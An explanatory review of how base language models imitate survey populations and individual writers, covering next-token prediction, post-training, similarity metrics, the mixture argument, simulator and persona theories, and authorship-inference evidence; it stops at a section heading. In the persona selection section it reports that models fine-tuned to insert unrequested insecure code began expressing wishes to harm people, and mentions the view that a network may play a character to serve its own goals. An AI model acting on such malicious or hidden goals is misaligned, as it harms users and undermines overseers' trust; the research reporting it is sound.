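# How base language models imitate populations, audiences and individual writers

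## Base models, assistants and how imitation is measured

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of books, web pages, forum threads and other documents, most of which people wrote. A model with only this training is called a base model. Few people have used one, because ChatGPT, Claude and similar products run on models that their developers trained further to answer as an assistant. Base models and assistants differ in how closely they can imitate human opinions and prose.

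### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at between 30,000 and 100,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with the probabilities summing to 1. In the paper's example, "nice" and "bad" are both likely after "Yesterday, the weather was", but "cat" is not. Text from much earlier also affects these probabilities. If the scene is a bar, "ordered a" should lead to "beer" more often than to "three course menu". Conditioning means using the contents of the prompt to narrow a model's predictions in this way.

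Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N the loss is

L = −(1/N) · Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If that token was "nice" and the model gave it 0.5, it adds −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 to the sum; had the model given it 0.05, it would add 3.00.

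This loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the real frequencies, so a model does worse if it puts too much probability on the most common word. Suppose that 60% of documents continue with "nice" and 40% with "bad". A model that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67, while a model that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98. The right probabilities for a given document depend partly on who is writing it.

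To generate text, software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token produces highly probable text that does not follow the patterns of ordinary language, as Shardlow and Przybyła (2022) explain in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*. Most systems therefore discard the least likely tokens and sample from the rest in proportion to their probabilities.

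A setting called temperature controls how often less likely words are drawn. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. T = 1 leaves the probabilities in the weather example at 0.6 and 0.4, T = 0.5 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31, and as T approaches 0, the probability of "nice" approaches 1. A researcher who polls a model at a low temperature will get fewer minority answers than the model's probabilities imply, and could mistake the effect of the setting for a property of the model.

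### From base model to assistant

A base model treats the prompt "What is the best way to learn to cook?" as the opening of a document, and its continuation depends on what sort of document that is likely to be. It might continue with five more questions, as in an FAQ, with a forum reply from someone who struggled at first, or with the first paragraph of a magazine article. A post-trained model would reply to the person who typed the prompt, probably with a list of steps and an offer of more help.

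*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, includes a real continuation by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants the same job. It ends with David writing a lukewarm reference. The model is continuing a piece of fiction rather than helping a user.

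A prompt alone can turn a base model into a rough assistant. In the older method, as Marks and colleagues describe it, the prompt is a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's part. One such prompt from 2021 opened with fourteen sample conversations. Similar prompts are still common in experiments. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) put three worked examples before every question for the base models, because base models tend to be unstable when they answer questions directly. It also tested a version with the list markers and emphasis removed from the examples, since models copy the formatting of examples as well as their content. Comparing a base model with an assistant therefore also means, to some extent, comparing two prompts.

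Post-training usually has three stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, lists them in the usual order: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss but applies it to example conversations in which the assistant replies as the developer wants. In preference training, a human or automated rater chooses between two replies to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used method for this. In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. The score may come from a second model trained to predict human ratings, or from a program that runs a check, such as whether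 a mathematical answer is correct.

The order of the training stages can vary. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the developers of Apertus 1.5 put reinforcement learning before DPO and added a final alignment stage, and one line of OLMo 3 models goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The change of goal matters more for imitation than the order does. Cross-entropy rewards matching the frequencies in a body of text, whereas a reward score can be highest when the model gives the same well-rated reply every time.

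The term "post-trained model" covers both "instruct" and "chat" models. In a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) distinguish instruct models, which can hold a conversation, from chat models, which are tuned further to be helpful and avoid harmful topics. They note that people occasionally use the two terms interchangeably.

The cleanest way to find out what post-training changes is to compare a base model with the assistant that its developer made from it. For frontier models outsiders can seldom do so, because the developers rarely release the base versions. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, wanted to know whether post-training makes models invent more references, and had to use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, since closed models offer no base version to compare with. (Invented references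 rose from 4.8% to 56.7%.)

Blankvoort and Dingemanse list some large public base models, including DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and the 675-billion-parameter base of Mistral Large 3. But most matched comparisons use much smaller models. Naboulsi's experiments use models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, *Represented but misread* uses models with 4 to 12 billion, and the stage-by-stage part of *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* uses models with 7 and 8 billion. Applying their findings to the largest systems therefore requires some extrapolation.

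### What there is to imitate

A model can imitate a population's opinions, the prose of a community or genre, or one person's style. A pollster who uses a model in place of Dutch voters needs answers in the right proportions, however they are phrased. A convincing imitation of a gardening forum needs posts that vary as real ones do, with typos, digressions and one-line replies. A ghostwriter needs one voice that stays recognisable across topics. A model could do well at one of these and badly at the others, so evidence about one should not be taken as evidence about another.

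Style is, roughly, how somebody says something rather than what they say. In *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style*, Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues define it as the distinctive patterns in the language of an object of study, such as a person, group or genre. These patterns can be in vocabulary, syntax, spelling or how the parts of a text connect. They may correlate with meaning but should not mainly measure it. The survey gives the example of a joke about a graduate student on a video call with his advisor, who "feels like the victim of a home invasion". When asked to rephrase the joke in the style of Wikipedia, GPT-5.2 kept the content but lost the original style and the humor, writing that the student "experiences the interaction as an intrusion into his private living space".

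Style and content are not sharply distinct, and *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) warns that separating them completely may be impossible. For example, a forum member who writes only about carburettors is easy to recognise, mostly because of the topic rather than the style.

### Measuring opinions

Researchers usually measure how well a model imitates survey answers by comparing its distribution of answers with the population's. Suppose a population answers a four-option question in the proportions in the top row below, and we test how closely three models reproduce them.

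| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| Model A | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Model C | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. For Model A that is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10: a tenth of the answers are in the wrong place. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. Wasserstein distance also counts how far the misplaced answers would have to move. Model A has put a tenth of the answers one step away from where they belong, which costs 0.10. Model B has put a tenth of them three steps away, at the opposite end of the scale, which costs 0.30. (Some researchers divide by the longest possible move,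 here 3, to bring the maximum down to 1.)

Total variation gives Model A and Model B the same score, although B's error is plainly worse. Wasserstein distance separates them, but it needs options with a natural order and treats the steps between them as equal, so it makes no sense for a question such as which party somebody voted for. Checking only the most popular answer can't replace either measure, because Model C gets that answer right but fails to represent the people who answered differently.

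A model can score well on both distances by matching the overall proportions, even if it gives young people the opinions of old people or combines answers to different questions in ways that no real respondent would. Zero is also an unfair target when the human data come from a sample, because a sample differs from its population by chance. A random sample of 100 people from the population in the table would differ from it by about 0.07 in total variation on average, and a sample of 1,000 by about 0.02.

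### Measuring prose and style

An authorship embedding represents a text as a vector, or list of numbers. Researchers train the embedding model on texts by known writers so that texts by the same person get similar vectors and texts by different people get dissimilar ones. Studies of imitation most often use LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations), which was trained on Reddit posts. The score for two texts is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. Some researchers report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity.

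A raw similarity score is hard to interpret without reference values from human writing. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) compared sets of five blog posts and found an average similarity of 0.756 between sets by the same blogger and 0.626 between sets by different bloggers. An imitation that scores 0.70 against its target therefore falls between the averages for the writer's own work and for someone else's. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) used Amazon reviews of about 700 words and found average distances of 0.197 for the same author and 0.371 for different authors. A threshold of 0.265 best separated the two groups. Converted to similarities, the averages are 0.80 and 0.63.

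The values do not transfer between settings. When Sawant used single posts instead of sets of five, the different-author average fell from 0.626 to 0.398. The embedding also became less reliable. It scored a same-author pair above a different-author pair 96% of the time with five posts, but only 76% of the time with one.

LUAR responds to both style and topic. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* reports that paraphrasing, which alters style and preserves content, drastically impairs this kind of embedding's ability to match texts to authors. In *STEB*, a benchmark for style embeddings, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) tested LUAR on deciding whether two passages share an author. It scored about 87 where topic gave clues and 61 where it gave none, on a scale where guessing would score 50.

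Embeddings of this type can also reflect a writer's group. Wegmann and colleagues found that several of them sort English essays by the writer's native language, so a high score may only show that an imitation resembles the writing of someone from the same group. Copying also isn't penalised. In Gupta and Ishihara's comparison of six assistants, Gemini 3 Pro seemed to be the best mimic until they checked for overlap and found that it had reused sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors reuse their own.

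A trained detector is a classifier that has learned from examples to tell human text from machine text. Commercial detectors such as Pangram estimate the likelihood that an AI wrote a passage. Researchers can also train a new detector on real and imitated posts from one forum, where accuracy near 50% means that the classifier can't tell them apart. Detectors catch regularities that readers overlook. But text can pass as human without passing as the work of a particular person, and a detector trained on assistants' prose may miss the output of a base model.

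Human judges settle whether an imitation convinces people, which is often what matters in practice, but they are poor at noticing traces of AI writing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until the drafts sounded like them. As measured by LUAR, the editing brought the drafts closer to each person's unaided writing. The edited texts still stayed much closer to AI prose, by 1.43 standard deviations. Yet participants rated them as just as true to their own style as what they had written alone.

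To save money, some researchers use a language model as the judge. In Sawant's test, the judge accepted only 30% of genuine same-author pairs, and its style ratings barely correlated with the LUAR scores (0.013). It gave its highest ratings to imitations that a model had written from a list of the author's traits, above even the author's real posts. Sawant attributes this to the list, which another language model had drawn up in much the same way as the judge drew up its checklist.

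## What next-token prediction implies about writers and groups

A training corpus contains text by a very large number of people, and the text is usually not labeled by author. A model trained only to predict the next token should still learn to predict differently for different writers, because doing so lowers its loss.

### The mixture argument

Suppose a document breaks off after "The new bypass is". A resident who lost half a garden to the road would probably go on with one word, and a lorry driver with another. The overall probability of a given next token depends on how likely each of them is to have written the document, and on how likely each is to choose that token:

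p(next | context) = Σ_w p(w | context) · p(next | w, context)

The sum runs over all writers w. Statisticians call this kind of weighted average of distributions a mixture. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) write this mixture as an integral over the states a speaker might be in, including emotions, beliefs and goals. So w can stand for a person, a group, or a person in a particular mood.

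Bayes' rule gives the weights:

p(w | context) ∝ p(w) · p(context | w)

Here p(w) is the writer's share of the corpus, and p(context | w) is the probability that this writer would have produced the text so far. Each new token multiplies a writer's weight by the probability that the writer would have used it, which shifts relative weight toward the writers more likely to use that token.

The second step concerns the loss. Let p be the true distribution of the next token x, and q the distribution that the model predicts. The model's average cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

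−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The first part is the entropy of p. It measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p, which is never negative and equals zero only when q and p are the same. In the earlier weather example, the entropy is 0.67, which is the whole loss of the model that predicted the true proportions. The model that predicted 90% and 10% had a loss of 0.98, and the extra 0.31 is its KL divergence.

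Since p is a mixture over writers, the loss is lowest when q equals that mixture. A model that reaches this minimum predicts as if it had inferred from the context how likely each writer was.

Working out who wrote a text helps a model predict it because writers differ widely. The formula alone doesn't show this, since it would be equally true if w were the day of the week on which somebody wrote the text. Working out the day would barely improve the model's predictions, because text written on a Tuesday is much like text written on a Wednesday.

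The loss also does not depend on anything inside the model. A table listing the right probabilities for every possible context would score as well as a network that represents writers, but nobody could fill it in. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 900 million pairs and 27 trillion triples, and Kong and colleagues point out that even a short sequence of tokens rarely recurs within one document. A model therefore has to rely on regularities that carry over from one text to another, including the habits of writers and groups.

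### Two groups and a cue

In an invented example, group A writes 90% of the text on some question and answers yes 30% of the time. Group B writes the other 10% and answers yes 80% of the time. With no cue to who is writing, an ideal model weights each group by its share of the text, so it outputs yes with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35.

Now the prompt contains a phrase that members of B are nine times as likely to write as members of A. The phrase multiplies the odds that the writer belongs to B by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1, so the probability of yes becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55.

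| Cue in the prompt | Odds that B is writing | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 35% |
| 9 times likelier from B | 1 to 1 | 55% |
| 81 times likelier from B | 9 to 1 | 75% |

A model that ignored the weaker cue would still predict 35% where the right figure is 55%. This would add about 0.08 to its loss on each such answer, so training rewards using the cue.

Even with the stronger cue, the model's figure is five points below group B's real figure of 80%. A pollster who used this cue to sample group B would get answers from a mix of writers, one in ten of them from group A. The answers would look reasonable, and the pollster could not detect the error from them alone.

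How strongly a cue favours group B over group A depends on how much more often B writes it. "As a retired miner, I think" raises the odds that the writer is a retired miner by a limited amount, because novelists, satirists and people pretending to be miners write it too. Pit slang that outsiders never use might raise the odds more, even though it doesn't describe the writer.

### One writer among a million

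The same arithmetic applies to individual writers. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, and twenty doublings multiply them by about a million, so picking one writer out of a million equally likely candidates takes about 20 bits. Suppose, again as an invented figure, that each token supplies 0.1 bits on average. The true writer's tokens are then typically only 7% more probable under that writer's habits than under a rival's, but about 200 tokens, or some 150 English words, still supply the 20 bits.

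At that point the true writer is a million times more likely than any single rival, but there are a million rivals, so the chance of having the right person is only about 50%. Another 100 tokens raise it to 99.9%.

Some rivals are much harder to rule out. If two colleagues write so similarly that each token supplies only 0.01 bits of evidence about which of them is writing, 200 tokens give odds of only four to one. However, confusing them does little harm to the predictions, because the evidence per token and the extra loss from using the wrong colleague's habits are the same quantity, a KL divergence. The more two writers differ, the more a model can lower its training loss by distinguishing them, and for writers this similar the gain is almost zero.

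*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proves a result of this kind. In-context learning means that a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie and colleagues assume that every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the layout of a short biography, that affects all its text. Their formula for predictions is the mixture formula with concepts in place of writers.

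They compare the right concept θ* with a wrong one θ. After n examples, the likelihood of the prompt under θ relative to θ* is exp(n · rₙ), where rₙ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If rₙ settles below zero, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially. That happens when

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up the evidence from all the tokens of one example. The right side is a penalty for the prompt's unusual format, since ordinary documents rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Pasting five unrelated posts into a prompt creates the same kind of break, and by this reasoning longer posts should overcome it more easily.

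The proof assumes that the model has fitted its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is one of those in the training data. The process it uses to generate documents is also far simpler than human writing. In experiments on small synthetic datasets, Xie and colleagues found that in-context learning depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. Larger models also learned better from the prompt than smaller ones with the same training loss. So two models with equal average loss may differ in how well they adapt to a writer.

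### Whose text it is

The weight p(w) is a share of the text, whereas a survey tries to count each person once. Suppose groups A and B in the example above are the same size. A survey of everyone would find 55% in favour, but the ideal model, given no cue, gives 35% because A's members write nine times as much. People who publish nothing have no weight. Developers change the shares further when they filter a corpus or repeat parts of it.

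The prompt also narrows which writers the model imitates. Text that follows a question about a bypass is likely to come from people who write about bypasses, who may hold stronger views than their neighbours. A perfect predictor would reproduce this skew. Kang and colleagues state that the model approaches the distribution of human utterances only if the corpus is representative. They do not say which populations the corpora over- or under-represent.

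Naming the group in the prompt can correct part of the imbalance, as the two-group example shows, but it can't supply opinions that members of the group never wrote down.

Text also records what people say, and Kang and colleagues note that people often fail to do what they say they will. Asking a simulated person what they will do therefore yields an intention at best. The researchers suggest setting the scene just after the event and asking what the person did, since accounts of past actions are usually more reliable. A pollster simulating an election, for example, could set the interview on the day after the vote.

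Word choices that vary with age or education appear in nearly everything people write. To fill in a personality questionnaire in character, a model needs a much rarer kind of text, one that pairs a person's word choices with a description of their character. To learn how two traits correlate, it needs texts that describe both traits in the same person. According to Kang and colleagues, simulated personality assessments match human norms well, but the correlations between traits are stronger than in real people. Accurate averages are therefore weak evidence that the individual respondents are realistic.

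### Rare writers

Learning an obscure writer's style barely reduces a model's average loss, so training does little to encourage it. Suppose a blogger's posts make up 100,000 tokens of a 10-trillion-token corpus, and predicting them from the habits of bloggers in general, instead of the blogger's own, adds 0.5 bits of loss per token (these figures are also invented). Averaged over the corpus, the increase is five billionths of a bit per token. An improvement of 0.001 bits per token on all text would change the average loss 200,000 times as much.

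Putting a little-known blogger's name in a prompt may do very little to make a base model imitate that blogger, even if every post was in the training data. The name of a columnist with thousands of widely quoted and reprinted articles is more likely to work.

Learning to pick up a writer's habits from the earlier part of a document lowers the loss on almost every document. In Kong and colleagues' statistical model of text, each prediction combines a linguistic part, shared by all documents, with a context part that differs from one document to the next. A network can learn the shared part from the whole corpus, but it has to estimate the context part from the current document. This is why writing samples in the prompt can supply a style that the weights don't hold.

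One of the assumptions in Xie and colleagues implies a limit on how closely a model can imitate a writer. If the model cannot represent the writer's combination of habits, Bayes' rule will lead it to the nearest combination it can represent. The model would then imitate a recognisable type of person and leave out the writer's more unusual habits.

### How real models fall short

Everything so far describes an ideal predictor, but real models have finite data, finite size and imperfect training. Kong and colleagues prove an upper bound on a transformer's remaining error in their statistical model, which depends on the network's architecture, the vocabulary, and the number and length of the training documents. They present their model as a starting point for analysis and don't claim that it generates realistic text, so the bound doesn't provide an error figure for any actual system.

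If q equals p, human text and the model's own output are draws from the same distribution, so the model should assign them similar probabilities on average. Kang and colleagues tested this on conversations, using seven base models and the assistants built from them. The base models gave the two kinds of text nearly equal probabilities, while the assistants gave human text much lower probabilities than their own output. A perfect imitator would also pass this test, but the averages could be similar even if a model made large errors about small groups.

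Small errors also add up, because the KL divergence for a whole passage is the sum of the average divergences at each token. A model that diverges by an average of 0.01 bits per token accumulates 10 bits over 1,000 tokens, so a typical human passage of that length is about a thousand times likelier under the true distribution than under the model's. A long imitation is therefore easier to detect than a short one, if the detector is good enough to use the evidence.

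A related worry is that a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes. One reply to a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, attributes this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The argument is that a model learns to continue human text but, when generating, increasingly continues its own output, so each mistake takes it further from anything it has learned to continue. In the reply's example, ChatGPT writes in a chess commentary that a queen has been captured when it hasn't, and then continues as if it had. Another reply objects that prompts are also unusual text, so there is no obvious reason for quality to fall steadily as the output grows.

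The mixture formula suggests that if a model imitating a writer produces a phrase that writer would never use, the phrase counts as evidence that someone else is writing, and later text will shift towards that other person. A model that matched the corpus exactly would not drift this way on average, because its generated documents would have the same distribution as the real ones.

### Language models as models of agents

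Several researchers have built broader accounts of language models on the same idea. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model predicting text can infer properties of the text's likely author, including beliefs and goals, and that these inferred properties then influence what the model writes. For example, a plausible continuation of "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" depends on what else a person with this belief would believe, although hardly anyone in the training data holds it.

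Andreas illustrates the claim with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions (type A), a third believe another set (type B), and a third believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other (type O). Each article is a list of ten propositions by a single author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model, on 10,000 articles with no information about the authors.

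Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with type B, and 36% only with type O. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, the network had learned which propositions tend to appear in the same article. A simple linear classifier predicted the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for type A articles, 89% of its output was type A.

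The authors in this first case are artificial and fall into just three types. Andreas's second case, a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, uses real text. They trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a reviewer was pleased, and it predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. The network had learned this distinction from prediction alone and used it in generation, though whether someone likes a product is a much coarser fact than who they are.

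Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer some theory on why such simple readouts work. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, they analyse a simplified kind of text governed by hidden yes-or-no concepts. They prove that the next-token objective, combined with how gradient descent (the usual training procedure) finds solutions, favours giving each concept its own direction in the network's internal space. For simplicity, they assume that the next token reveals every concept, whereas a writer's identity emerges only over many tokens.

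The network trained on the encyclopedia generates articles that contradict each other, so only the authors it imitates have anything like a consistent view. Andreas therefore does not conclude that a language model has beliefs of its own.

### Simulators and role play

*Simulators* (2022), an essay published under the name janus, describes the model as a simulator and the people and things in its text as simulacra. It compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern a person's behavior without having that person's goals. Likewise, a model can continue the speech of two characters with opposite aims without having either aim. The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of capability up to the model's own limit.

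The essay also criticizes the idea that a model holds a set of people and the prompt selects one. Most useful prompts never occurred in the training data. Users can combine familiar parts into a new situation, such as a particular person in a particular room, and the model can continue that too. Each generated token also changes the prompt. The w in the mixture formula should therefore include people who never existed but could have written the text. This makes targeted imitation more flexible, but a simulated respondent may correspond to nobody in the population.

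Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, take up the simulator idea and suggest describing a dialogue system as playing a role. They compare it to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part, because the role isn't settled when the conversation starts. In their example, a user asks a system to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. The system keeps its answers consistent with one another without choosing an object, and when the user gives up, it names one that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, a different object may appear.

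The same thing happens to an imitated person, as the two-group example can show. The model doesn't pick a person at the start, but its answers within one conversation become more consistent with each other. Suppose a second question divides groups A and B exactly as the first did. Before any answers, the probability of a yes is 35%. If the model answers yes to the first question, the probability that the writer belongs to B rises from 10% to 23%, and the probability of a yes to the second question rises to 41%. If the model answers no to the first question, the probability of a yes to the second falls to 32%.

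The results of a simulated survey therefore depend on whether all the questions go into one conversation. If each question starts a new conversation from the same short description, each answer may come from a different imagined person, and most of the links between answers disappear. Kang and colleagues similarly note that a few demographic traits fit an enormous number of people, so two runs can produce respondents whose other traits conflict without the model making an error. They advise adding each newly expressed trait to the prompt, or starting from a long life story that fits roughly one person.

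Shanahan and colleagues also argue that a base model has no authentic voice of its own, so an abusive or threatening reply doesn't expose its real character. In their view, the question of what a base model thinks of the bypass has no answer until the prompt gives some indication of who is speaking. They take no position on whether simulacra exist as separate representations inside the network, so their account describes behaviour and makes few predictions that an experiment could refute.

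### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues extend the idea from base models to assistants, and acknowledge Andreas, janus and Shanahan among their predecessors. According to their persona selection model, pre-training teaches a distribution over personas, and post-training reweights it. Training the assistant to give reply y to message x raises the weight of personas who would say y in that situation. The result is still a distribution over possible assistants, which the prompt can narrow further.

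Some evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments with unexpected side effects. Models trained to slip insecure code into their answers to ordinary programming requests also began to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but insecure code suggests malice only when nobody asked for it. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

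Marks and colleagues also cite studies of models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled the malicious behaviour after fine-tuning. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction that separates assistant-like behaviour from other behaviour. This direction was already present in the base models, where it appeared to represent helpful, professional humans.

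This evidence is limited because Marks and colleagues mostly explain results that were already known, and the theory is flexible enough to have explained some opposite results. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so one could have argued beforehand that training a model on insecure code would produce a careless but friendly assistant. Marks and colleagues also caution about the evidence from inside models, where features that carry over from pre-training may simply be easier for researchers to find and interpret.

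Some results fit less well. In one experiment, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it will get a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The user's message stops just before the result, and the model has to complete it. Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of this test, the base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. The assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to come from the user, and the same could happen when a post-trained model is used to imitate other people.

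Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning is only conditioning. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. The views they discuss range from one in which the network is a neutral engine and all the goals belong to the character, to one in which the network has its own goals and plays the character to serve them. They expect that much more post-training could make the persona account less useful, although they had not noticed this during 2025.

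The uncertainty mostly concerns assistants. The persona selection model adds little to the mixture argument for base models, but it gives a reason to expect that the other personas remain in post-trained models with less weight. How much less has to be measured.

### Prediction and imitation

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objects to much of this vocabulary. He argues that predicting a person is harder than being one. Someone who makes up the nonsense phrase "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo" can say whatever comes to mind, but a predictor has to give "mongo" a high probability before it appears. Similarly, writing down two prime numbers and their product is easy, but if the product comes first in the text, predicting the primes requires factoring it. He also considers working out exactly who is speaking a hard inference problem in its own right.

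Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do. One commenter objected that the comparison makes no sense without a standard of performance, since human brains also predict their sensory input and none do so perfectly. Yudkowsky answered that he was rebutting a narrower claim, that a system trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it.

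The argument holds for the narrower claim that the loss keeps rewarding better prediction beyond the level of any single writer. It also gives a reason not to treat a convincing imitation as evidence that the model reasons the way the imitated person does.

The mixture argument still holds, because a model still gets the lowest loss by matching the distribution of human text. When a word is unpredictable, the model does this by spreading probability over the words the person might have used. A sample from this distribution will rarely be "mongo", but it may be the right kind of nonsense, which is enough for an imitation. Similarly, a pollster needs the right share of yes answers but doesn't need to know who would say yes. Imitation becomes as hard as prediction only where the content has to be correct, as with the prime factors.

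Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who guesses which mistakes her character would make and performs them without being error-prone herself. Current models do this only partly. Kang and colleagues report that base models reproduce many typical human errors, but usually at lower rates than real people. They also report that both base models and assistants struggle to leave out knowledge that the imitated person would lack. A simulated survey of what the public knows about science would therefore probably make the public look better informed than it is.

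## Evidence that models infer who is writing

According to the mixture argument, a model trained to predict the next token should carry information about who wrote the text in its prompt. Researchers have tested this by comparing losses, by measuring the probability a model gives to a name, and by asking the model directly. Most of the recent tests question assistants, so they are weaker evidence about base models than some of the older tests.

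### One network per author

In the simplest test, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small network on each of eight classic authors, including Jane Austen, Herman Melville and Mark Twain. Each network was of the same type as OpenAI's GPT-2, started from scratch and learned only from 643,041 tokens of its author's books.

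The researchers held back one book by each author and measured every network's loss on it. In all ten repetitions, which used different books and passages, the network trained on the book's own author had the lowest loss, so choosing the author by lowest loss was right 100% of the time. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

They then tried the method on the fifteenth *Oz* book, which was first published under L. Frank Baum's name but which most scholars now credit to Ruth Plumly Thompson. The network trained on Thompson's books had the lower loss. Comparing losses also identified the right author for one non-*Oz* book by each writer, so the networks had learned more than the setting of the *Oz* books they were trained on.

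To find out what the networks relied on, Stropkay and colleagues retrained them on altered texts. The networks reliably distinguished six of the eight authors when a placeholder replaced function words such as "the" and "of". They distinguished five when only the function words were left, and three when parts of speech replaced the words. Vocabulary and function words both help identify an author, and grammar alone helps less.

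A whole book is a lot of evidence, though. A difference of one nat in log probability corresponds to a factor of e, or about 2.7, in probability. If the wrong network's loss is 0.01 nats per token higher, the right author's network gives a 100,000-token novel a log probability 1,000 nats higher. The researchers had also sorted the books by author beforehand, whereas a base model has to discover the differences in unlabeled text. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) comes a step closer to that situation. It uses one general model for all writers and measures how probable a text becomes when the prompt demonstrates the style of another text.

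### A name as the next token

*Language Models Model Us* recounts a well-known early observation by janus that the base version of GPT-4 identified the prolific essayist Gwern, with 92% confidence, from a 300-word comment.

janus didn't ask the model a question. The prompt was the text of the comment followed by "- comment by", so the next token had to begin a name, and the interface returned the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. For " gw" the value was −0.167, and e to that power is 0.846. Another 7.5% went to " G", the start of the capitalised name, which brings the total to 92%. Because the figure comes straight from the model's output distribution, it doesn't depend on a lucky sample.

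For a second comment under the same post, by the AI researcher Beth Barnes, the model gave " Beth" a probability of 5.9%, behind three other names. When the prompt contained Gwern's comment instead, " Beth" got only 0.005%, so Barnes's own text had raised the probability about 1,100-fold. Gwern's text raised " gw" only about 35-fold, from 2.4% to 85%. Barnes's comment therefore held more evidence about its author than Gwern's did. Gwern's high score came partly from a high starting probability, as Bayes' rule would lead one to expect for someone who comments so much.

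Davinci-002, a weaker OpenAI base model with the same training cutoff, gave the correct names probabilities of 1.3% for Gwern and 0.01% for Barnes. GPT-4 base gave them probabilities about 66 and 576 times higher, gains of 4.19 and 6.36 nats. Newer text about the two people can't explain these gains, because the models' cutoffs were the same. Still, this evidence is anecdotal and covers only two comments.

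### Age, gender and education

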